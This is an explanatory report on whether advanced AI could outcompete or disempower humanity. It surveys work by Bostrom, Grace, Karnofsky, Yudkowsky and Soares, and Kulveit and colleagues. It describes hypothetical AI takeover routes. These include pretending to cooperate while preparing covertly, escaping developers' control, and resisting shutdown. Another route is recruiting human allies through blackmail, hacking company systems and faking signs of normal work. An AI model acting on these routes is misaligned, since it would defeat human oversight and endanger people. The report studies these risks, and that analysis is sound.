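# Could a More Capable AI Outcompete Humanity? Technological and Strategic Advantage Against the Human Head Start

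## What it would mean for humans to be outcompeted

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do work that once took human thought, such as translating a text, writing software or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, each system did one kind of task. Newer systems do many kinds, and several companies now openly aim to build ones that surpass people at nearly all of them. AI safety researchers, who study how such systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, disagree about what would happen if one of those systems, or a large population of them, had aims that conflicted with human ones. Some expect the more capable side to control the future. Others answer that humans would start with nearly all the world's money, weapons, factories and legal authority, and would use them to resist.

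The best-known statement of the worry is a comparison with gorillas. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on a machine in the same way. He also wrote that humans have the advantage of making the first move, and much of the dispute is about how much that advantage would help.

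### From capability to power

The claim that an AI could outcompete humanity runs through four steps:

1. An AI gains an edge in *capability*, meaning how well it performs tasks, including planning, research and persuasion.
2. The edge yields better technology and better strategy than humans have.
3. Technology and strategy bring *power*, the ability to change the world as one wishes.
4. Humans find that they cannot take control back.

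A rival outcompetes humans if it does better than they do in conflict, markets or politics, and humans lose control as a result. This can happen without an attack.

Capability often does not bring power. A gifted prisoner, for example, has very little. Bales (2025), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, takes power to be roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money or control of computing and energy technology. Power therefore depends on resources, access and allies as well as capability, and anyone who claims that a more capable AI would outcompete humanity has to explain how it would get them.

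*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, at nearly every cognitive task. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) shows that experts' use of the word ranges from AI that surpasses the brightest individuals to AI that surpasses all of humanity combined. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) explains why these are so far apart. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them, so an AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would not out-invent a society. Grace grants that AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could take over. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and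 Dung, 2026) describes something near that upper end, suggesting that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues from four premises: AI capable of disempowering humanity is practically possible by 2100; someone will build it; alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) is a hard technical problem; and misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity because doing so serves a wide range of goals. Dung concludes that if an AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to, it will succeed. This inference is safe only because "capable" here means able to beat everything humans would do to stop it. Whether AI could overcome human resistance is therefore part of the first premise.

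The reply is that humans can interrupt the sequence at any step. They can ration the computing power that an AI needs to improve. They can narrow the gap by using AI tools themselves, and Grace argues that an AI should be compared with people who have state-of-the-art tools. They can also refuse to build what an AI designs, deny it money and authority, and shut it down. Grace also separates two assumptions. The first is that whoever has more control today will have a still larger share of it tomorrow. The second is that whoever has more intelligence today will have the larger share of control tomorrow, even against someone who holds more of everything else. Grace finds both questionable, and the claim that a more capable AI would outcompete humanity depends on the second.

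James Fearon, a political scientist, makes a narrower argument about nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon answers that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful. They think controlling a superintelligence determined to thwart its makers would be like small children controlling an adult, and that the only chance to stop it would come before it reached that level. This comparison depends on a gap of that size, and leaves open whether the gap would appear before people noticed and reacted.

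### Takeover, extinction and a slow loss of influence

An AI is *misaligned* when its goals conflict with what humans want. Whether an AI is misaligned is a separate question from what it might bring about if it were powerful, and an argument that it would bring about one outcome often doesn't support another.

*Takeover* is the seizure of control by AI systems against human resistance, so an argument that AI would take over has to show that it would win. To win, it would need what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to dominate the world. How large the advantage must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

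An AI could drive humans extinct without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage, for instance if it perished with them. Destroying is often easier than ruling, but the AI would still need some way to reach everyone, including people in remote places. An AI could also take over without causing extinction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that an AI robustly aiming to avoid harming humans would not drive them extinct, though it might still take control of their future.

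The slow route requires no battle. In the version that Amadori and colleagues describe, people gradually cede control as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social roles, and weapons play little part. An argument for this outcome has to explain why people would keep handing over those roles and why they could not take them back later.

*Disempowerment*, the lasting loss of human influence over the future, can happen violently or peacefully. Bales distinguishes three forms. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build good lives, including the ability to secure food, shelter and social ties. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its say in how civilisation develops, which could happen even if everyone lived in comfort. Bales cautions that AI systems gaining power does not by itself show that humans lose it.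 The most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and Bales considers the case for expecting this speculative.

### What humans start with

The *head start* is what humans already hold when the contest begins. An AI would not need to capture all of it.

Knowledge is the easiest part of the human head start for an AI to share. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do this because earlier generations passed on what they worked out, and because people now cooperate through networks. An AI can read much of what those generations recorded, probably better than any person can. Some knowledge is harder to get from text, such as what people learn by copying one another or what is built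 into the layout of a working factory.

Industry is a part of the human head start that an AI would find harder to acquire. At present, people make, maintain and guard the chips, power supplies and data centres that AI systems need. That gives humans *leverage*, meaning something they can withhold or a penalty they can impose. This leverage lasts as long as the AI lacks *independence*, measured by the share of its output that it could sustain without human labour and institutions. An AI seeking permanent control would have to replace this industry or secure the cooperation of the people who run it.

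Money, legal rights, allies and a reputation for honesty matter to an AI that works inside human society, but it might have none of them. Its owners may keep the money it earns, the law may not let it own property or vote, and people have good reason to distrust a system whose values they cannot check. Grace thinks such handicaps could keep AI systems from gaining much power even if they were somewhat cleverer than people. An AI with its own industry could ignore most of these handicaps, but one without it would need at least some humans to act on its behalf.

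An AI could outcompete humans without owning armies, police or nuclear arsenals if it kept humans from using them against it. It could do this through sabotage, deterrence or persuasion, or by giving nobody a reason to use them.

Sheer size also matters. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A ten-thousandfold rise would bring it to a modest fraction of world output. A project that started with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredth of the increase to reach the same size. Another participant, diegocaleiro, objected that a project need not outproduce everyone, because it might be enough to control a well-chosen part of the economy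 or to steal wealth faster than the world creates it. Christiano thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal without serious repercussions.

Humans do not hold their head start jointly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that an AI-driven takeover is surely easier when the AIs assist willing humans who already have a lot of power. Although the paper predicts very fast technological progress, it still treats existing power as a serious advantage. This suggests that AIs could get around the human head start by working with people who want to use their power against other people.

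### Why an AI would compete at all

An AI could come into conflict with humans without hating anyone. Most goals are easier to reach with more money, energy and computing power, and nearly impossible to reach after a shutdown, so a system that pursues almost any goal hard enough has a reason to gather resources and stay switched on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an AI that manages a company's supply chain. To keep deliveries efficient, it might line up backup suppliers, hold on to its own computers and resist shutdown at critical times. Rendall and colleagues stress that harm to people could follow as a by-product, and they quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer whose hydroelectric scheme floods an anthill without any malice towards ants. Grace doubts that this reasoning extends to takeover, because taking over the world would require enormous resources and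 most goals can be reached with fewer. Whether an AI would find takeover worthwhile depends partly on how easily it could win. The likelihood of a conflict of aims is a separate question from who would win one, and this report assumes from here on that the conflict exists.

### How often people make the argument

The bare argument from superior capability is less common in public debate than its fame suggests. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, December 2025) used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview programme that has featured many AI researchers and executives. A September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 and contains 209 conclusions about AI as a threat to human existence: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

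The researchers then grouped the chains by the mechanism each relied on. In the most common pessimistic mechanism, found in 14 chains from 12 speakers, a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans and overrides or displaces them. Six chains from four speakers rely on the capability gap alone. In these, a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit people, who can't control it or negotiate with it.

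Arguments from the head start are scarce as well. The most frequent optimistic answer, with 10 chains from 10 speakers, is that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists. Four speakers relied on oversight, unplugging and kill switches. Two cited the years it takes to build computing infrastructure, and one argued that an AI dependent on human infrastructure would die out if civilisation collapsed. The optimists more often doubted that superintelligence was near than explained how humans would defeat it. These are small counts from one podcast, and its early episodes long predate today's systems. The extraction looks sound, since two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation.

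Truong and colleagues also paired pessimistic chains with optimistic ones to find the premises where they split. The guests mostly wanted the same things but disagreed about how the world works. Beliefs about cause and effect made up 40 per cent of these root disagreements, forecasts 26 per cent, and judgements about what is good or bad 11 per cent.

### Where the positions part

Between those who expect a more capable AI to win and those who expect humans to hold on, the main points of disagreement are:

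- whether superior skill can make up for far smaller resources, and where it stops helping;
- how quickly a technological lead could grow, and so how much warning humans would get;
- how well AI systems do against opponents who notice what they are doing and respond;
- whether humans could cut off the electricity, chips and factories that an AI depends on before it had its own;
- whether humans would act as one side, and AIs as another, or alliances would cut across the two;
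- whether people would resist a loss of control that came gradually and brought benefits along the way; and
- whether a stronger AI would gain more by seizing what humans have than by trading with them or sharing.

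## The case that AI would win through better technology, better strategy and greater numbers

People who expect AI to win a contest with humanity usually give one of two reasons. The argument from quality is that an AI far better at thinking than any human group would develop technology and strategies that people could not match. The argument from quantity is that AIs no cleverer than skilled professionals could become so numerous that they outproduced and outfought humanity. The arguments rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the other. For example, doubting that superintelligence will ever exist gives no reason to think that people could beat a billion AIs of ordinary professional ability.

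### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom gave the argument from quality its standard form in *Superintelligence*, where the sixth chapter lists the skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), the next post in Grace's reading group on the book, sets out what each skill is for:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
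- social manipulation, for escaping human control and winning support;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escaping control;
- technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance and space transport; and
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

Bostrom says an AI has a "superpower" in one of these skills only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilisation combined. A program that broke into computers better than any living hacker would not qualify unless it also outdid all the world's intelligence agencies, software companies and criminals together.

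An AI would not need all six at the start, because it could use some to get others. Strong AI research skills might let it build social skills for itself. Participants in the reading group's discussion suggested several more routes. An AI that was superb at persuasion could get human researchers to improve the rest of its mind. One that was superb at hacking or business could get money and, with ordinary social skills, hire those researchers. One superb at inventing could sell its inventions. Each route leads to intelligence amplification, which could then supply any skills the AI still lacked. Strategic skill is the least useful by itself, because a plan needs someone to carry it out.

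Most of these conversions depend on other people, who can refuse. The group considered an AI that could only trade shares. One participant feared it would gather trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on research into more general AI. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets permanently before letting one actor dominate them, and would make people turn up in person and sign on paper. The same doubt applies to any superpower that works through prices, contracts or bank accounts, because it lasts only while everyone else honours them. Hacking and weapons research depend less on other people's consent.

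Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work, causing an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in capability), and acquires the superpowers it lacked. Third, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be cooperative and, if necessary, escaping human control. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition.

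Better strategy matters most while the AI is acting covertly. A good enough strategist would never attempt a coup that people could detect and stop, so people would have no failed attempt to learn from. But the AI must become good at hiding its intentions before anyone notices them, while its developers can still inspect it, copy it and switch it off.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, points out that the superpowers closely resemble the goals he expects almost any AI to have. Intelligence amplification matches the goal of cognitive enhancement, and technology research matches the goal of technological perfection. The critique also calls Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers "virtually all domains of interest", fuzzy. If those domains include hacking, persuasion and making money, a superintelligence has most of the superpowers by definition, and the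 only question left is whether anyone could build one. If "intelligence" means something narrower, such as skill at reasoning, Bostrom needs a further argument that this skill would lead to the other abilities.

### Technology that a defender cannot foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would easily lose a contest with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, and Soares is its president. Their chapter on the subject is titled "We'd Lose". According to the book's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter covers how AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage.

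Much of their case is about technology that nobody has invented yet. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of the online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a scientist in 1850 would have found it very hard to guess many of the inventions of the next hundred years. People facing an AI with much better science would be in a similar position, and even careful preparation might miss the weapon it used. The argument is hard to test because nobody can name the winning weapon or show that none exists.

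Yudkowsky and Soares try to narrow the uncertainty by asking what physics allows, and they use living things as proof that tiny factories can copy themselves and follow instructions. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. Like all living cells, they contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and assemble proteins. An AI that understood these factories well enough could write new instructions for them or design a better replacement for the ribosome.

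They think it could do a lot better, because natural selection is a poor engineer. Natural selection is slow. A mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 per cent, which is a lot, takes on average 768 generations to spread through 100,000 interbreeding organisms. It also has to start from what already exists, and struggles to make several changes at once when none of them helps alone. The giraffe's throat nerve, for example, runs down the neck, loops around the main artery from the heart and climbs back up, a trip of fifteen feet, because the same nerve took a direct path in fish. Natural selection also builds with weak materials. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and may be thousands of times weaker. Weak bonds make proteins easier to evolve, but a designer who can plan ahead has less need of that.

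Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence running on existing hardware would think at least 10,000 times faster than people. They grant that it would have to wait for physical experiments, but they doubt the wait would hinder it much.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best historical example is a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit in a cube of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide. Feynman knew that this was physically possible because DNA already stored information even more densely. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the lecture as a success for their method, since computer memory has moved a long way toward the density Feynman described. But after more than sixty years of enormous investment, a two-terabyte memory card holds only about a fifty-seventh of the information in Feynman's cube, in a storage element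 nearly five times as wide. Biology supports the claim that much better machines are possible, but it is little guide to how soon anyone, human or AI, could make them, and the outcome of a war could depend on that timing.

The method also leaves out the early stage, when the AI has designs but no factory. According to a review in The Spectator, the book accepts that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first, and might have to manipulate them. The review describes an experiment that Yudkowsky ran in 2002, in which a person playing an AI locked in a box had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper, over online chat, to let it out. The gatekeepers had heard that the AI was dangerous, and the player could offer them nothing of value, yet at least two of them opened the box. So persuasion can work on people who have been warned. But those gatekeepers knew that no real AI would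 escape, and two successes don't show how often a determined person would give in. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

The argument also assumes that AI can rise well above the best human organisations. MIRI's *The Problem* gives several reasons to expect this. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The birth canal limits the size of the human brain, while adding computing power to an AI can be as simple as connecting more chips. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, a later system, became stronger than any human player in three days without seeing any human games.

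Go is a favourable case for AI, however, because its rules are fixed and a program can easily play itself millions of times. Nobody can do that with a new weapon or a coup. How quickly AI would pass humans in other fields is also open to dispute. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one reader asked whether AI passing humans "very soon afterwards" could mean anything up to ten years. Someone replied that a passage of the article was hyperbolic, but defended its basic point that skilled humans are far below the best performance possible. That point can be right even if AI takes decades to improve that far, although slower progress would give people more time to react.

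### The comparison with other apes

The argument from quality draws on a comparison with apes. *Superintelligence 8* describes Bostrom's view that humans succeeded through "slightly expanded mental faculties", which allowed better cultural transmission, so substantially greater intelligence would bring extreme power. MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* adds that a relatively small set of differences from chimpanzees made physics, software engineering and heart surgery possible, without humans evolving a separate ability for each. If a small improvement in minds once had such wide effects, another improvement might too.

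Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, objected that this history is selective, because a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's advantage over people to a human's advantage over a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the advantage of an elephant, which is far more intelligent than a mouse but has never controlled what happens to mice.

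A likely explanation for this pattern is culture, the inherited knowledge that lets Grace's Bob live so much better than Alice, the Stone Age genius. *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* notes that the peak of chimpanzee culture is using twigs to pull termites out of a mound, as it was ten thousand years ago. Over the same period, humans went from stone tools to spacecraft with very little change in their brains, so greater individual intelligence can't explain the progress. Even well-equipped people fare badly without the right inherited knowledge. In 1854 Isaac Strain, an American naval officer, led an expedition into the forests of the Darién, in what is now Panama. The party was motivated and cooperative, but it could not feed itself from a forest where the Cuna people had lived well for centuries.

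Brains still matter. One participant in the reading group pointed out that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. Another answered that stone tools, clothing and fire were enough for that, and that the vast rise in human power since then has been cultural. It seems reasonable to think that human brains had to pass a threshold before culture could accumulate, and that accumulated culture then produced most of the rise in human power. The next increase in intelligence may not cross another such threshold.

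This weakens the inference from one very clever AI to control of the world. It does not put AI at a general disadvantage, because an AI would start with most of humanity's written culture. A contributor to the same discussion drew the opposite lesson from Bostrom's remark, arguing that if better transmission made humans powerful, an AI that stored, shared and retrieved knowledge better than people do might become very powerful even without deeper insight. Another participant thought that the returns on better transmission were already diminishing. Either way, the corrected comparison supports the case for a large society of AIs more than the case for a single very clever one.

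The comparison with chimpanzees has another weakness, unrelated to intelligence. Chimpanzees did not build humans, supply their food or foresee their rise, whereas people make the machines that AI runs on, and many are already arguing about how to keep control of it. The comparison shows what can happen when one species develops separately for a very long time, so it is a poor guide to a contest in which AI depends on humans for electricity.

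### Infrastructure that people would hand over

An AI with brilliant plans would still need servers, laboratories and factories. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that gives its author's views and not the institute's, argues that people will have handed over much of this before any conflict starts, simply because AI is useful. In 2016 Google used an AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 per cent. Gains like that soon become the level everyone expects. According to the essay, AI safety researchers once debated how strictly companies would isolate an advanced AI, and whether it would get more than a single text channel to trusted staff. Companies now routinely let their models write and run code, and customers rush to connect the models to every tool and database they have.

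The essay then argues that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to be among the most capable systems. Because such systems are also the most useful, people would already have put it to work across much of the economy. It could take over what it was running, or use it to build its own power supply and supply chains.

Competition pushes firms to follow an AI's advice without taking the time to understand it. The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to work out the reasons for each recommendation, and the other simply follows the advice. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more, so firms that insist on understanding their AI fall behind. The example works well for trading but less well where a single mistake can ruin a company, or where a regulator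 makes every competitor carry out the same checks.

Shutting the system down would also become harder over time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics protested that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. AI might become similarly hard to switch off in medicine. If a hospital uses AI to save two hundred lives a week instead of one hundred, removing the AI means letting a hundred more people die each week. The essay grants that people could physically switch everything off, but argues that they would not agree to do so in time, because the harm from shutting it down would be clearer than the danger of leaving it on.

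The Edison case shows how little disruption a country will accept for a ceremony. Governments have accepted far greater disruption in wars and pandemics, when most people could see the danger. So the essay is more persuasive about a threat that experts still dispute than about one that has already killed people.

Using a system widely is also different from giving it control. A program that schedules operations in a hospital can't order the hospital to make a weapon, and thousands of such programs don't form an army unless they pursue a common plan. *Takeover Not Required* gives good reason to expect that AI would have broad access. To turn that access into power, the AI would still have to escape the limits on each job, coordinate across many jobs and keep that power after people noticed.

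### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known argument that AI could win through greater numbers in 2022. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, he sets superintelligence aside and imagines AIs that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He assumes that they want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, then asks how many there would be.

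The answer depends on a gap between the cost of creating an AI and the cost of using it. Developers *train* a model by running an enormous number of calculations once, and each copy of the finished model then needs far less computing power to do its work. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with biology to forecast the computing needs of advanced AI. They date from 2022 and describe a hypothetical system arriving around 2036:

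1. Training the AI takes 10³⁰ calculations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work by a single copy.
4. A year has about 32 million seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is roughly 300 million years.

The computing power used to create one AI would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky writes that this would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If training took three months rather than a year, the same computers could run more than a billion copies at once.

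The result depends on the ratio of the compute used to train the AI to the compute needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. Raising that figure alone to Cotra's estimate leaves about 30 million copies, which is a very large workforce but nowhere near a rival to humanity. Karnofsky says that using all of the report's central assumptions would give a higher total than his, since they also make training take much more compute, but the AI would then arrive later.

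More recent trends mostly suggest that AIs could become very numerous. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that *effective compute*, computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, is growing about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, then round down. A decade of such growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion, which in principle would let developers run more copies than there are people on Earth for every AI instance they can run today. They caution that more advanced AIs may each need much more computing power, and that developers may use much of the increase for research instead of running more copies.

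Karnofsky treats the first few hundred million copies as a starting point. They could earn money to rent more hardware, and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. If each had the skills of a well-paid scientist, engineer or trader, they might soon have an economy at least as large as the human one.

In Karnofsky's scenario, people could still switch off the servers, so most AIs would behave well until they saw a real chance of winning, as populations do when an uprising looks hopeless. Meanwhile, some would try to secure what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories safely. They might use promises, money or blackmail to recruit human allies, who would buy the property so that it looked like an ordinary human business. They might exploit security flaws in a company's computers and fake signs of normal work. If they already operated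 drones and other military equipment, they could defend some territory or strike a deal with a government. A headquarters with enough weapons and allies could deter attack, as some small countries do.

Karnofsky argues that restricting the number of AIs would bring a different danger. The world would be full of computers that could run human-level AI but weren't doing so, which the researcher Carl Shulman compares to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI that broke into enough servers, or found a few people to rent them, could multiply quickly and face little competition for space.

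Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a rapidly growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks this should alarm people, and it probably should. But people on another planet would have their own food, factories and territory, and nobody on Earth could cut off their power. Karnofsky's AIs would run in buildings owned by their opponents until they secured a headquarters, so they would be most vulnerable early on.

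The argument from quantity does not depend on unknown physics or on AI exceeding human ability. It does depend heavily on the AIs sharing an aim that sets them against humans and coordinating without too many of them reporting the plan. Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among companies and governments would help if the AIs were all on the same side, but he assumes from the outset that they are. The argument also assumes that more copies mean more capability. Three hundred million copies of one model may all overlook the same thing, whereas that many people would bring different experience and make different mistakes. This lack of variety matters little for routine work such as writing software or searching for security flaws, but it could matter a great deal in planning a war.

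### What digital minds can do that people cannot

An AI differs from a human worker in other ways besides being easy to copy. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. They describe these as general properties, so we can only infer how much they would help an AI in a contest with humanity.

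*Input and output speed* is how quickly an AI can take in and produce information. Current language models can read several books in seconds. During a conflict, an AI could read all of an opponent's leaked correspondence before a human analyst finished the first folder. Fast output helps only if the AI controls something that can respond quickly, such as software or a swarm of drones.

An AI's *internal processing speed* can increase by running one line of thought faster or by running many in parallel. An AI that decides faster than its opponents could act several times before they respond. This would be a great advantage in a cyberattack but would help much less in building a power station, because faster thinking doesn't make concrete set sooner.

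Better working memory and memorisation could improve an AI's strategy even without deeper insight. Human organisations divide big problems among departments, which often misunderstand one another. An AI with a large enough memory could consider supplies, terrain, alliances and the state of every computer network together, and notice connections that separate departments might miss.

*Substrate independence* means that the same AI can run on any computer powerful enough for it, and could perhaps move between computers while running. Destroying one data centre would not destroy an AI that could run elsewhere. This gives less protection if few other computers are powerful enough, as might be the case for a very large AI.

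*Lossless replication* copies an AI's accumulated experience as well as its program. An army that loses its best officers takes years to train new ones, whereas an AI could restore a lost copy from a backup or make a million copies of one excellent hacker. Backups would also let it take risks that no human soldier would accept. But defenders who captured a copy could run it repeatedly in simulated situations to learn how the others were likely to behave.

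*High-bandwidth sharing of experience* would let every copy benefit when one found a gap in a defence. Copies of the same model could even exchange the adjustments that training makes to them, without putting the lesson into words. Genewein and colleagues note, however, that watching what another agent did is sometimes not enough to learn how to make good decisions. Heavy sharing would also keep the copies alike, so a trick that fooled one might fool them all.

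Speed and memory mainly strengthen the argument from quality, because they make each AI more capable. Moving, copying and sharing mainly strengthen the argument from quantity, and they also help address the problem culture poses for the ape comparison. Human knowledge passes slowly through speech, writing and years of schooling. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that cultural evolution would eventually be much faster among superintelligent AIs than among humans. People would also gain from better computers, but the researchers think AIs would gain disproportionately, widening the gap.

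Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. They add that even such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Computers may use more energy than biological or other analogue systems for the same work, and they have to convert signals back and forth to interact with the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence could build molecular machinery, but Genewein and colleagues write that even progress far beyond human level would not guarantee that AI could reshape matter at will with nanobots.

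## The case that humans would lose control without a fight

If people gave an AI control of what they had already built, it would not need secret weapons or a covert headquarters. Some researchers expect competition between people to lead them to hand over control. Firms, governments and armies that let capable AI make decisions would do better than rivals that kept people in charge, so each handover would make sense to whoever made it. Together, the handovers could leave humans with little say. This would require less of AI than a takeover would, because the systems would need no common plan and each could do exactly what its owner asked.

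### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. Its starting point is that economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will. People steer these systems partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. It would fade as AI took over the work, and votes and purchases would then count for less too.

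Employers pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend those wages on things they want, which gives firms a reason to produce those things. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and much of their influence over what firms produce. They also lose their role in economic decisions, because a firm that waits for a human manager to approve every choice will be slower than one that doesn't.

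A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak an illegal order or delay carrying it out. A government that used AI for policing and paperwork, and taxed AI companies instead of workers, could ignore a general strike. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares this with *rentier states*, which live off oil income and so have less reason to look after their citizens. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on jobs and services for citizens. But both countries still illustrate the worry, because they show that a government can keep people comfortable without answering to them. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has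 remained one, so a country's institutions when the money arrives probably matter a great deal.

Culture depends on people to pass it on, so an idea that ruins its followers usually spreads less well. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, and learned which material held their attention, harmful ideas might spread without healthy human followers.

People often use one of these systems to correct another. Voters can break up a monopoly, and a free press can expose a corrupt minister. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this protection would weaken across all the systems at once. Companies with few human workers could spend their profits on lobbying, governments that relied on those companies for revenue would hesitate to restrain them, and AI-written media could make the arrangement seem normal. At first the loss might be only relative, with people growing richer while their share of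 influence shrank. It could become absolute, leaving people unable to secure what they need to live.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them and organise against it. They may also act in anticipation, just as customers who fear that a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects serious social conflict and thinks the trend could stall or reverse.

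This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline, but its strength depends on when people resist. A strike is powerful while employers need the strikers and much less so afterwards, so people would have to resist while they still had something to withhold. Conflict could also speed up the handover, since a government that feared its own citizens or a foreign army would have more reason to automate its forces.

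### Selection among firms and among AIs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) explains the pressure to delegate to AI as a case of evolution. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones and some variants spread faster than others, even without genes. AI meets these conditions because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds.

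In Hendrycks's scenario, a company's staff at first check everything its AI produces. After months without a serious mistake, the company drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones, such as creating a new marketing campaign based on what worked before. To let the AI carry out its plans, the company gives it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this fall behind their competitors.

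Selection also acts on the AIs. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to earn more and be copied more often. AIs that make themselves hard to remove will outlast those that are easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls the winners "selfish", meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whatever they intend, so an AI that puts someone out of work is often selfish in this sense.

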